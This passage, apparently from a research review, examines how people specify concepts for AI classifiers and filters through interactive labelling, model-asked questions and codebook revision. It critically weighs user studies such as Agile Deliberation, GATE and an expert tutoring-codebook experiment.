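salads: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(1.61 / 3) ≈ 0.97

juices: 0.4 + 0.5 × √(1.61 / 1) ≈ 1.03

The rule picks the juices. They look less useful, but one viewing is little to go on.

The paper's appendix gives a simpler score for the system as built:

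score = 0.5 × mistake rate + 0.3 × comment rate + 0.15 × exploration + 0.05 × diversity

The mistake rate is the share of images seen in the cluster that the classifier got wrong, and the comment rate is the share the user commented on. Exploration is higher for clusters with many unseen images, and diversity measures how much the user's own ratings vary. Selecting clusters by this score seems more likely to result in repeated returns to one topic. If exploration runs from 0 to 1 and an unopened cluster has no recorded mistakes or comments, that cluster can score at most 0.15, while a familiar cluster with a 40% mistake rate scores at least 0.20.

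Images in one cluster can be doubtful for different reasons, so the system next groups them by reason. It takes 25 images from the cluster and has a vision-language model classify each one. The model then assumes that the user disagrees and states, in one sentence, what ambiguity in the definition could explain the disagreement. It leaves the sentence blank if the image is clear-cut. The system compares the sentences and looks for at least five that make nearly the same point, for example about how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may have. The user then sees the matching images side by side, perhaps showing dishes with a drizzle, a spoonful and a thick coating of sauce, which makes it easier to set the limit.

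### From labels to new wording

The user labels the five images, each shown with the classifier's decision and reasoning. If she disagrees with the classifier, she can add a casual comment, such as "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope". A language model expands the comment into a full explanation and writes five candidate definitions. The system keeps the three that do best on the current images, then adopts the one with the highest F1 on all the labels the user has given so far. She can edit this definition.

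Say that this is her second round and she has labelled ten images, five of them in scope. Two of those five are lightly dressed salads from this round, and this round's other three images are salads covered in sauce, which she rejected. The three remaining candidates might compare like this:

| Proposed change | In-scope images accepted, out of 5 | Images wrongly accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
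| Exclude any dish with a creamy sauce | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Exclude dishes covered in creamy sauce, but allow a light drizzle | 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Exclude mayonnaise only when it is the main item | 5 | 3 | 0.77 |

The system adopts the rule about the drizzle. Using all the labels partly protects earlier decisions, but with only ten labels, the difference between 0.75 and 0.77 means almost nothing. The system also judges a revision partly by the labels that prompted it, so it can choose a candidate because it fits these particular salads.

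Automatic methods can limit this. The system in *From Errors to Rules* (2026) shows the rewriting model some correctly classified items as well as the mistakes. Without the correct items, the model tends to write a new rule that is too broad and misclassifies items the prompt already handled. *Goldsmith* (2026) describes a method that revises a definition against a small set of labelled examples, 15 in one run. A model first explains which boundary in the definition caused the errors, and a separate step rewrites the definition. The instructions forbid copying the examples or their answers into the definition. Both methods assume the labels are correct, so they can't help a user who has mislabelled an example or changed her mind about it.

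### What nine people achieved

Agile Deliberation builds on earlier work that assumed people knew what they wanted. *Agile Modeling* (2023) let 14 people build image classifiers in under 30 minutes each by labelling pictures. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) cut the labelling from about 2,000 images to 100 by having a language model break the concept into simple questions. For "gourmet tuna", these include whether the image contains food and whether it shows a tuna steak. A vision model answers the questions and writes a caption, and the language model then reasons from the answers to decide whether the image fits the concept.

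Toubal and colleagues tested their method on healthy dishes and got an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.55 from asking the vision model directly. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.84, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The added detail had made the classifier much stricter, though nobody had specified which stricter definition they wanted.

Wang and colleagues used Modeling Collaborator, running on newer models, as an automatic baseline. They recruited nine people from their organisation, none of whom had moderated content professionally, for two 90-minute sessions each. In one session, participants used Agile Deliberation. In the other, they found borderline images with a search engine and edited the prompt by hand, and could consult the detailed prompt Modeling Collaborator had produced. Participants spent about 45 minutes on a definition and then labelled 200 test images.

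Nobody can define healthy food afresh an hour after defining it once, so each person worked on a different concept in each session. The other concept was "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The average F1 scores, measured against each participant's own labels, were:

| Concept and group | First definition | Automatic decomposition | Participant's finished definition |
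|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, assisted | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, assisted | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With assistance, people gained 0.11 and 0.10 over the first definition, and 0.06 and 0.08 over the automatic decomposition. The second gain is more interesting because the model had already added plenty of plausible detail but lacked information about the person.

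The finished classifiers were still poor. For healthy food, the assisted group's precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44, so an average participant would have rejected more than half of the images their classifier accepted. F1 fluctuated between rounds but trended upward, and longer sessions might have helped.

### Two groups with different ideas of healthy food

The comparison with manual work is much weaker than it looks in the table, because the two groups for healthy food started far apart, the manual group at 0.82 and the assisted group at 0.48.

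The gap must come largely from the participants' labels. If everyone started from the same short description, as the procedure implies, the first classifier accepted the same test images in both groups. Suppose it accepted 100. The assisted group agreed with 33 of them, which were 99% of all the images that group considered healthy, so its total was about 33. The manual group agreed with 73, which were 92% of its total of about 79. The manual group therefore counted more than twice as many images as healthy food, and because its labels happened to agree with the model's, there was little for any tool to fix.

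The group that had assistance with "healthy food" may have been stricter to begin with. The same people worked manually on "paid to play", and the same arithmetic shows that they were the stricter group there too. This counts a little against the possibility that they became stricter by spending 45 minutes on borderline images of salads before labelling the test images.

Because the two groups' scores aren't comparable, Wang and colleagues compare gains over the first definition instead. That doesn't solve the problem, because someone who starts at 0.82 has far less room to improve than someone who starts at 0.48. For healthy food, the contrast between a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.03 is therefore almost no evidence about the system. It does suggest that deliberation is worth the trouble when a person's idea differs from the common one.

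Paid to play offers a fairer comparison, where the gains were 0.11 with assistance and 0.08 without. That difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, because the nine participants were split between two systems, with perhaps four or five in each group, and their final scores had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05.

### Easier, but not clearly clearer

Every participant used both systems, so the survey is less vulnerable to differences between groups. The average ratings were:

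| Survey item | Assisted | Manual | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort needed for good performance | 3.11 | 4.67 | Yes |
| Feeling insecure, stressed or annoyed | 1.67 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 3.22 | 4.56 | No |
| Frustration | 1.78 | 2.33 | No |
| Success in articulating ideas | 5.56 | 5.11 | No |
| Ease of creating a comprehensive definition | 4.11 | 4.00 | No |

All nine people preferred Agile Deliberation, and it evidently made the work less unpleasant. But ratings barely changed on the two items most relevant to the quality of the specification, which were about articulating ideas and writing a comprehensive definition. According to the paper's abstract, participants reported a clearer understanding of their concept. The ratings give that claim little support, so it rests mainly on the interviews.

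People working manually tried an average of 7.3 searches and tended to focus on one kind of doubtful case. One kept looking for healthy food mixed with fried food. Another explained in an interview that it is hard to search for images that contradict your definition when you don't know where its borderline is. With assistance, people considered a wider range of problems, including high-carbohydrate ingredients, dishes still being prepared and pictures where food wasn't the main subject.

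It isn't clear that the borderline images caused the improvement. The example definition above excludes pictures where food isn't the main subject, but the system proposed that category during scoping, before it had retrieved any borderline images. Wang and colleagues didn't test any component on its own. The manual group lacked the guided scoping, the retrieved images and the automatic rewriting, so any of these could account for the difference. The researchers argue that experts find examples and refine definitions as one activity, which is a reasonable design principle but doesn't show which part works. Running the same system with random images instead of borderline ones would have been a useful test.

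### Taking the definitions elsewhere

A definition that states what a person wants should also help a different model. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, then gave the finished definitions to two open-weight models. The gains in F1 over the first definition were:

| Concept and group | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, assisted | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
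| Paid to play, manual | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Healthy food, assisted | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Healthy food, manual | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The assisted definitions improved on the first ones in every case, so their benefit isn't limited to wording that suits Gemini. For "paid to play", however, the manual definitions improved more than the assisted ones on both new models, which reverses the result of the only reasonably fair comparison in the study.

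Wang and colleagues suggest that assisted definitions are richer and more complex, and that stronger models benefit more from them. The rise from 0.06 to 0.10 on paid to play is consistent with this, but healthy food shows no such rise. The system may also have partly tuned the text to Gemini by always picking the wording that scored best with it. The manual group started lower on paid to play, at 0.36 and 0.38 on the Qwen models against 0.46 and 0.49, so it had more room to improve. In absolute terms, the assisted definitions still finished ahead, by 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger. With so few people, the safest conclusion is that both kinds of definition carried over and neither clearly did so better.

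### Who picks the revision?

Agile Deliberation chooses the new wording itself and lets the user edit it afterwards. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) gives users more control and tests whether this makes a difference. Each of its comment filters has an overall description, separate rules for what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples. The system classifies every comment five times, in shuffled batches, and asks the user to label 20 comments, giving priority to those with inconsistent results.

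For each revision, the user can pick one mistake and explain it, usually by correcting an explanation the model has drafted. Alternatively, the system groups the mistakes by apparent cause and the user picks a group. The system then proposes edits, each adding or changing a single rule, and the user chooses among them.

A study with sixteen social media users, all students, compared this method with ProTeGi, which is fully automatic. ProTeGi takes random batches of examples, has a language model describe what is wrong with the prompt, rewrites it freely and keeps the versions that score best. Participants chose either to catch political hate speech or to find comments that share cultural knowledge about food. They labelled 200 comments before seeing any filter, and the researchers held back 100 of these for testing. Both methods then revised the same starting filter for three rounds.

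The published F1 scores were 0.756 with user control and 0.749 without, a negligible difference. These figures can't be right, because an average F1 can't exceed the midpoint of average precision and average recall, which were 0.717 and 0.599 with user control. The table probably swaps F1 with accuracy, in which case the F1 scores were 0.638 and 0.630. Either way, the difference is under 0.01.

All 16 participants nevertheless preferred to be in control, though they found it mentally demanding. They also rated the revisions as easier to understand and more effective than the automatic ones. Wang and colleagues concede that a few memorable examples, or participants' own effort, may have influenced that last rating. *Prompting in the Dark* found similar satisfaction among people whose prompts had hardly improved.

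F1 also may not have measured everything people wanted from control. One participant cared more about catching racism and xenophobia than about catching comments that were merely mean, and another would rather filter too little than too much. F1 weights every missed comment equally, so a filter that fixed the mistakes they cared about might not score any higher. A third benefit was that people could correct their own labels. One realised during the revisions that some comments should never have been labelled "catch", while the automatic method kept optimising for the old labels. But not everyone used this control thoughtfully, and several just fixed the first mistake they saw.

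### Three weeks on YouTube

Wang and colleagues then built the method into a tool called Puffin and gave it to ten YouTube creators, whose channels ranged from under 500 subscribers to over a million. The creators made 41 filters in three weeks. Twenty-three were for moderating comments such as spam, sarcasm and speculation about the creator's relationships, and 18 were for finding welcome comments, such as video ideas or questions about life in a wheelchair.

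Labelling the first 20 comments helped some creators notice that their preferences were unclear, as borderline examples should. One creator, who covers natural disasters, thought he knew what he wanted to catch until he had to choose, and then found "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". His remark illustrates elicitation better than any of the F1 scores, though it comes from only one person. The deployment had no comparison group or test set, so the filters' accuracy is unknown.

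The steady activity also doesn't show that people would do this unprompted, because the study paid each participant $100 and required at least one new filter, regular checking and at least three revisions every week. Six of the ten said they were still using Puffin or would like to. The others mostly had too few comments to need it. Running Puffin with the GPT-4 model of the time cost an estimated $20 to $30 per person per week, so the researchers loaded only each creator's latest 1,000 comments at the start. Cheaper models should have reduced that cost since.

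The creators wanted to set the boundary precisely when a filter removed comments from a public channel, but preferred whatever was quickest when it only collected comments for them to read. Some requirements were beyond the tool, however carefully they revised the wording. One creator wanted a filter to catch only personal attacks on herself, but it caught two viewers insulting each other in a thread. The filter processed each comment without the rest of the thread, so it lacked the context needed to identify the target of the insults.

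## Asking questions compared with showing invented examples

People who can't describe what they want in a paragraph can often describe it fairly well in an interview. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the interviewer, in a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A model questions the user for a few minutes, then reads the transcript and predicts how the user would judge new items. The user never writes a definition, so the transcript is the whole specification. The interviewer can ask about preferences in general terms or show invented examples, and the experiment tested both on the same tasks.

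### Weighing effort against agreement

A perfect specification isn't much use if it takes a week to write. Li and colleagues therefore look for a way of questioning people that makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over users:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification, which could be a transcript, a written prompt or a set of labels. C(s) is the effort it takes the user, measured for example in minutes or words typed. f is the user's judgments, and f̂(s) is a model's predictions when given s. A measures how far apart f and f̂(s) are, for example as the share of items on which they differ. The weights α and β set how much effort and disagreement matter.

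Suppose the moderator could spend ten minutes on a careful prompt and get a filter that disagrees with her on 12% of comments, or spend five minutes answering questions and get one that disagrees on 15%. If avoiding one percentage point of disagreement is worth one minute to her, the total is 10 + 12 = 22 minutes for the prompt and 5 + 15 = 20 minutes for the questions, so she should answer the questions. If it is worth two minutes, the totals are 34 and 35, so she should write the prompt.

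GATE does not calculate the formula, which only states a goal. It gives GPT-4 a task description and the transcript so far, and tells it to ask the most informative question it can about something new. GPT-4 has no score for uncertainty or disagreement to guide its choice.

### Three kinds of question

GATE came in three forms. For the comment filter, they might produce questions like these:

- an invented example to label: "Should the filter remove 'The mayor's haircut cost more than the new library'?"
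- a yes-or-no question: "Do you want to allow insults aimed at people who hold public office?"
- an open question: "When does criticism of someone's work become an attack on the person?"

The moderator can easily react to the invented example, but her reaction may decide only how that one comment is classified. The yes-or-no question covers a whole class of comments, though she could answer it without picturing any of them, just as she could approve a proposed criterion. In answering the open question, she might mention something GPT-4 would never have suggested, but only if she can already put it into words.

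People could type whatever they liked in reply to any of these prompts, which makes the comparison less clear. For example, GPT-4 invented a case and asked one participant whether it was ethical to steal bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant replied with both a rule and its limit, accepting stealing to feed the family but objecting to stealing to get back at the corporation.

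### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues registered the experiment and its analysis in advance. They recruited 388 people, mostly through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person used one method on one task for up to five minutes and then judged a set of test items. The tasks were to say which of 16 online articles they would read, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in each of 28 situations, and whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address.

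A model couldn't do well on these tasks just by learning the common view, because participants disagreed. Their answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as for a question that splits people 77 to 23.

For comparison, some participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences. In the article task only, two more groups labelled real news articles instead. One group received articles at random, and the other in rotation from 15 clusters to keep them varied. Each combination of method and task had 19 to 31 participants.

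GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each participant would answer "yes" to each test item. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The final score was the average improvement over GPT-4's predictions with no information about the person. A second, time-weighted score was the area under the curve of this improvement across the five minutes. For example, if two methods both end with an improvement of 0.10, one that climbs steadily has an area of 0.25, while one that climbs to 0.10 in the first minute and stays there has an area of 0.45.

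GATE had a higher final score than user-written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons and a higher time-weighted score in 7 of 10. Three forms on three tasks would make nine comparisons, so it isn't clear where the tenth comes from. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts on every task, although the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. On the article task, GATE also did significantly better than having participants label real articles, particularly when it asked open questions. Participants generally found GATE less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no.

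These results are modest for anyone building a filter. The scores improve when GPT-4 becomes more confident in predictions that were already right, which wouldn't change what a filter keeps or removes. Li and colleagues also measured how well the probabilities ranked the "yes" items above the "no" items, but the gains there were generally smaller and varied more, so fewer of the differences were significant.

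### Why written rules failed for email addresses

In the email task, only invented examples gave a significant gain over no elicitation. GPT-4 did slightly worse with written prompts than with no information about the person, though this could be noise.

A rule that someone writes in good faith can make a model do worse than it would with no instructions. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted "user@domain.edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule. A model that followed the rule would reject that address, while a model with no instructions would presumably accept it, because its training data includes many like it.

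An invented example avoids this problem by showing the person an address and recording the reaction. A more abstract question might not, since someone asked "Which endings should be allowed?" could still forget some. This plausibly explains the result, but the three email groups that used GATE had only 19 or 20 people each. The fact that only one form reached statistical significance is weak evidence that it was better than the others.

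People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test items and 3.9 afterwards. In the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the moral and email tasks, GATE's questions raised more issues that people hadn't considered than they did in the article task, where people presumably know their own tastes fairly well.

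### Which form is best?

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title. It has the same 388 participants but emphasizes open questions instead of the yes-or-no questions singled out in 2023. It reports that open questions beat the other approaches for articles and email addresses and matched written prompts on the moral task. On email addresses, open questions beat written prompts even though they brought no significant gain over no elicitation, because the prompts had done so badly.

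The revised version also reports that Mixtral, an open-weight model, performed about as well as GPT-4 in some settings, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. In early trials, Li and colleagues let people talk freely with the model, but its replies became repetitive or strayed from the task, so they restricted the model to one type of question.

Both versions report the same experiment, so the change of emphasis between them doesn't come from a replication. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants and a current model. The data don't support a firm ranking of the three forms. A practical tool would probably combine them anyway, using a broad question to find out what the moderator cares about and then invented comments to check that she meant what she said.

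Later work gives some support for mixing questions and examples. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that asking for the label of an example is one kind of question, so a system can choose between examples and other questions on the same basis. It also describes a way to make the choice less biased towards the model's most likely reading of the task, which should help a moderator whose rule departs from common usage. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a trained questioner tended to start with broad questions and move on to detailed ones.

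### Did the questions change people's minds?

If GPT-4's questions shifted people's preferences towards the answers GPT-4 would give, GATE would look good at predicting preferences it had helped to create. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared, for each test item, the share of people who answered "yes" after using GATE with the share who did so after writing a prompt. The shares were close, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

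But comparing group averages can miss individual changes of mind. Suppose 15 of 30 people would remove an insult to a minister. After the questions, five of them decide to keep it, and five of the others decide to remove it. The share is still 50%, although a third of the group changed their minds. Also, only 26 to 30 people wrote prompts for each task, so chance alone would typically move the share for an evenly divided item by nine or ten percentage points.

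The comparison also can't detect whether people became more consistent with what they had just told GPT-4, which would make them easier to predict without shifting the average. Participants could reread their transcripts while judging the test items, and some did. Li and colleagues told them to go with their intuition if it conflicted with the transcript, but couldn't verify that they had.

A stronger check would have each person judge the same items before and after answering the questions. It would also need a group that answered no questions, because Kulesza and colleagues found that people's labels change over time anyway.

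The wording of a question can affect what a system learns from the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that varied only the question people answered when stating their preferences. Some wordings deliberately favoured a particular assumption about how people choose. Systems that learned from those answers, using the matching assumption, behaved near-optimally more often than systems that learned from answers to a neutral question. In GATE, a model writes every question, so its wording may also affect the results, even though GATE isn't designed to steer people.

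### Less checking after a good conversation

Questions can also affect how carefully people check what comes next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people, using everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before an assistant made its recommendations, and the other half got the recommendations without being asked anything. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that each broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week installation time when the limit was one week.

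| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood but did not trust the assistant more in general. They also accepted faulty answers more often when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

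Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the questions made the answers fit people's preferences better, though a better fit didn't affect whether a lock would arrive on time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the better fit from the effect of the conversation itself.

GATE's participants had no recommendation or written definition to review, so the earlier check could not have found this effect. If a tool asked a moderator about politicians and then drafted a rule for her, she might be most inclined to skim the part about politicians, even though the model could have misunderstood her answer there.

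### Models that notice a gap but don't ask

GPT-4 asked questions in GATE because its prompt told it to. Without such a prompt, a chatbot given a vague instruction will usually answer instead of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that requested clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

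Compared with people, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to several people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to unclear scope. The moderator's question of whether politicians count is about scope.

Newer models still tend not to ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, and sometimes also some of the details, from real requests made to a commercial assistant. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases. The researchers then tried to change this behaviour in Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each version asked something.

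| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With a prompt to ask questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained on the best sample dialogues | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| Trained by comparing possible questions | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

With the prompt alone, the model asked questions roughly as often when nothing was missing as when something was. GATE avoids this problem because the model keeps asking until five minutes are up, so it doesn't have to decide whether to ask. A tool that should ask nothing when a definition is already complete will probably need more than a prompt.

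How often models ask questions also varies by model and by the software around them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models a tool for asking the user questions during long office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four agent programs, which manage a model's context and tools. When instructions were unclear, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one program and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

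Huang and colleagues also found that agents seldom ask about missing constraints, the closest thing in their test to a moderator's unwritten exceptions. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule that the agent hadn't seen. The researchers estimated that if every question the agents asked had received a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were. Agents can tell when a goal is missing, but a task can look complete without its constraints, just as the rule "Remove any comment that attacks another person" looks complete without its exceptions.

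The latest models ask questions more often, but not always about the right thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole test, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were not about any requirement.

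Better training may well fix much of this, but researchers often test it on simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions and summarise the replies, relies on conversations generated by GPT-4. Li and colleagues had also tried simulated users, and got results similar to those from real people for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments. Deciding what counts as a personal attack is surely more like making a moral judgment than checking an email address.

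The simulated users in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also know exactly what they want, and reveal each missing detail when the model asks about it. The results therefore show that a model can learn to recover a rule that someone has decided on but not written down. The researchers note that real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, and a moderator who has never thought about politicians has no hidden answer to recover. The training method in *Asking What Matters* (2026), which is about software engineering, favours questions that the user can answer. This is a sensible way to save a programmer's time, but the most useful question for the moderator may be one she can't answer straight away.

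## Editing proposed text, answering questions or labelling hard cases

A moderator with a list of disputed comments could check a model's rewrite of her definition, answer questions about the disputes, or judge the comments herself and explain why. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He and colleagues compared these three methods on their tutoring codebook, starting each time from cases on which a panel of six models had disagreed.

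### Six months of tutoring transcripts

The project studies what tutors do in online maths lessons for pupils aged about 9 to 18. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first drafted the codebook's labels from earlier work on teaching, and how two veteran teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences revised them while coding real sessions. Some labels differ only slightly, such as "restating", where the tutor repeats the student's words exactly, and "revoicing", where the tutor says the same thing in a different way. Agreement between the two experts, corrected for chance, rose from 0.65 in the first formal round to 0.78 in the second, after they had clarified the definitions.

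The experiment by He and colleagues starts from the January 2026 codebook. Each of its 29 labels (30 with "none") had an explanation, but the lists of examples and borderline cases were often sparse. Between January and July, the experts labelled another 4,032 tutor utterances from 110 sessions, discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, and revised the codebook as they went. The experiment used these labels as the test set and the July codebook as the standard to beat.

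The disputed cases came from 6,595 utterances in 165 other sessions, which the experts had never seen. The six models had labelled these utterances with the January codebook.

### Three uses for one dispute

Suppose a student says "I took three from both sides, so it's four", and the tutor replies "So you subtracted three." Some models label the reply revoicing, while others label it restating or neutral feedback. Each workflow uses this disagreement differently.

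- **Reviewing text.** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the disputed utterances, along with the six models' labels and reasons, and proposes new text for every entry. Nobody has told it which label is right, so it has to guess. An expert sees the old and new text side by side and accepts, rejects or edits each part.
- **Answering questions.** The model first describes the recurring ambiguity, such as how much the wording must change before a repetition counts as revoicing. It then writes six questions about each label, on matters such as what must be present, what to exclude, and where a neighbouring label begins. The expert answers in prose without seeing the transcripts or the models' labels, and the model rewrites the entries.
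- **Labelling cases.** The expert reads the utterance in its conversation, picks any label in the codebook and has to give a reason. She doesn't see the models' labels, or know which label's disputes led to the choice of this utterance. The model then rewrites the entries, under instructions to take every new rule from something an expert wrote.

Each of the two experts reviewed the text for six labels, answered 36 questions and labelled 60 utterances. The questions and the labelling exercise used the same 12 labels, but the experts swapped labels between the two tasks so that neither worked on the same label twice. The reviewed text covered 12 different labels.

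### How the codebooks scored

The six models labelled the test set using each codebook. He and colleagues combined the models' answers in eight ways and averaged the results. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of utterances whose label matched the experts' consensus. The last column shows F1 for the ten labels that the models had disagreed about most, weighted by how often each label occurs.

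| Codebook | Entries open to change | Accuracy (%) | F1, most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| January codebook | 0 | 53.4 | 0.295 |
| Model's revision, no expert | 30 | 53.1 | 0.323 |
| Reviewed text, other entries as in January | 12 | 52.0 | 0.263 |
| Reviewed text, other entries revised by the model | 30 | 53.7 | 0.346 |
| Answers plus disputed cases | 12 | 55.2 | 0.356 |
| Answers only | 12 | 56.2 | 0.391 |
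| Answers plus described ambiguities | 12 | 58.0 | 0.432 |
| The same, applied to neighbouring labels too | 25 | 60.5 | 0.526 |
| Labelled cases with reasons | 24 | 64.9 | 0.568 |
| July codebook | 30 | 57.8 | 0.429 |

The codebook based on labelled cases matched the experts on about 286 more utterances than the July codebook. It scored higher with all eight ways of combining the answers, but these all used the same predictions, so they count as one result. Each row also represents a single codebook, and the scores might have changed by a point or two, or more, if GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the entries a second time.

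The disputed labels cover 28% of the test utterances but account for 63% of the overall gain in F1 from labelled cases and 85% of the gain from the best set of answers.

Without an expert, the model's revision produced no overall improvement. In earlier trials by He and colleagues on 586 utterances, three methods of revising the codebook without expert labels scored between 48.7% and 51.5%, below the 55.0% for the unrevised text. This makes sense, because a model can detect that other models disagree about "So you subtracted three", but their disagreement doesn't show what the experts would decide.

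All four codebooks based on answers used the same 72 answers, yet their accuracy ranged from 55.2% to 60.5%. Giving the model the disputed cases as well as the answers produced lower accuracy than giving it the answers alone. Letting the model apply an answer about one label to the neighbouring labels added 2.5 points with no further work from the experts. The 5.3-point range is wider than the 4.4-point gap between the best answer-based codebook and the labelled cases. How a tool turns expert input into text may therefore matter as much as the kind of input it collects.

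### Is reviewing a poor use of experts?

He and colleagues suggest that asking experts to check and edit proposed text may not be the best use of their time. They cite the mostly disappointing results of *Prompting in the Dark*, but participants in that study wrote their own instructions rather than reviewing proposed ones. Reviewing clearly did badly in the tutoring experiment, but it was also at a disadvantage in several ways.

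The experts spent much less time editing the proposed text, an average of 53 minutes each, compared with 179 for the questions and 169 for the labelling. One expert got through the 30 proposed passages in 26 minutes and changed 223 words. The other took 81 minutes and changed 1,293. He and colleagues don't report how many passages each expert accepted, edited or rejected. They also don't score the two experts' entries separately, which might have shown whether the slower review produced better text.

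Reviewing also came first, then the questions, then the labelling, with one to two weeks between tasks. The best scores rise in the same order. One expert said afterwards that "the quality of my responses changed as I worked", so practice could explain part of the rise.

The two best codebooks changed 24 and 25 entries, while the experts reviewed only 12, so it is fairer to compare codebooks in which just 12 entries changed. Among these, reviewed text scored 52.0% and answers scored 55.2% to 58.0%. The remaining gap of at least three points is the best evidence in the experiment against reviewing.

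Even so, He and colleagues used a different set of 12 entries for reviewing than for the other two workflows. Reviewing got the four most disputed labels, four from the middle of the ranking and the four least disputed, while the other workflows got the labels next to these. The most disputed labels happened to be rare. The four that the experts reviewed received about 3% of the models' votes on the unlabelled transcripts, compared with nearly 7% for the four hard labels in the other workflows. Even a perfect definition of revoicing would therefore hardly have changed the overall score. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because F1 on the most disputed labels fell from 0.295 to 0.263 with the reviewed text.

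Comparing two of the codebooks partly shows whether the reviewers or the proposals caused that fall. Both used the model's text for the 18 unreviewed entries. For the other 12, one used the model's proposals unchanged and the other used the versions that the experts had checked. The checked versions raised accuracy from 53.1% to 53.7%, and F1 on the disputed labels from 0.323 to 0.346. The experts' edits therefore seem to have helped slightly, but the proposals they were editing were poor.

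The instructions for writing the proposals may be partly to blame. Each codebook entry has a list of "near hits", which resemble the label but don't qualify, and a list of "near misses", which only just qualify. The prompt appears to have swapped the two. It told the model to fill the near hits with utterances that most models had given the label, and to invent near misses that failed one of the criteria. The prompt for the weakest of the four codebooks based on answers contained the same wording, but the prompts for the better ones did not. Nobody has measured the effect, but a list of qualifying examples under the heading "close but not quite" could easily mislead a model.

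Length alone can also lower accuracy. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026), a small amount of added context brought most of the improvement on two classification tasks, and adding more sometimes made accuracy worse. But length can't be the main problem here, because the successful workflows added text too.

The experiment therefore counts against having a model guess where the boundary lies and an expert then edit the guess. It doesn't test having experts decide the cases first and then check what the model writes from their decisions. No expert reviewed the text produced from the labelling exercise, and an hour of review might have been worthwhile. People can also review types of hard case instead of finished wording. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), a model groups hard cases into general types and the user decides which types to add to the codebook. Its developers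 report a favourable user study.

### Experts who had already decided

The two experts had finished the project before the experiment began. They had agreed on labels for 4,857 utterances, including the entire test set, and each estimated that the work took them about 300 hours. The cases in the labelling exercise came from separate sessions, so no test answers leaked into the codebook. But a high score means that the codebook conveyed views these two people had already spent six months working out.

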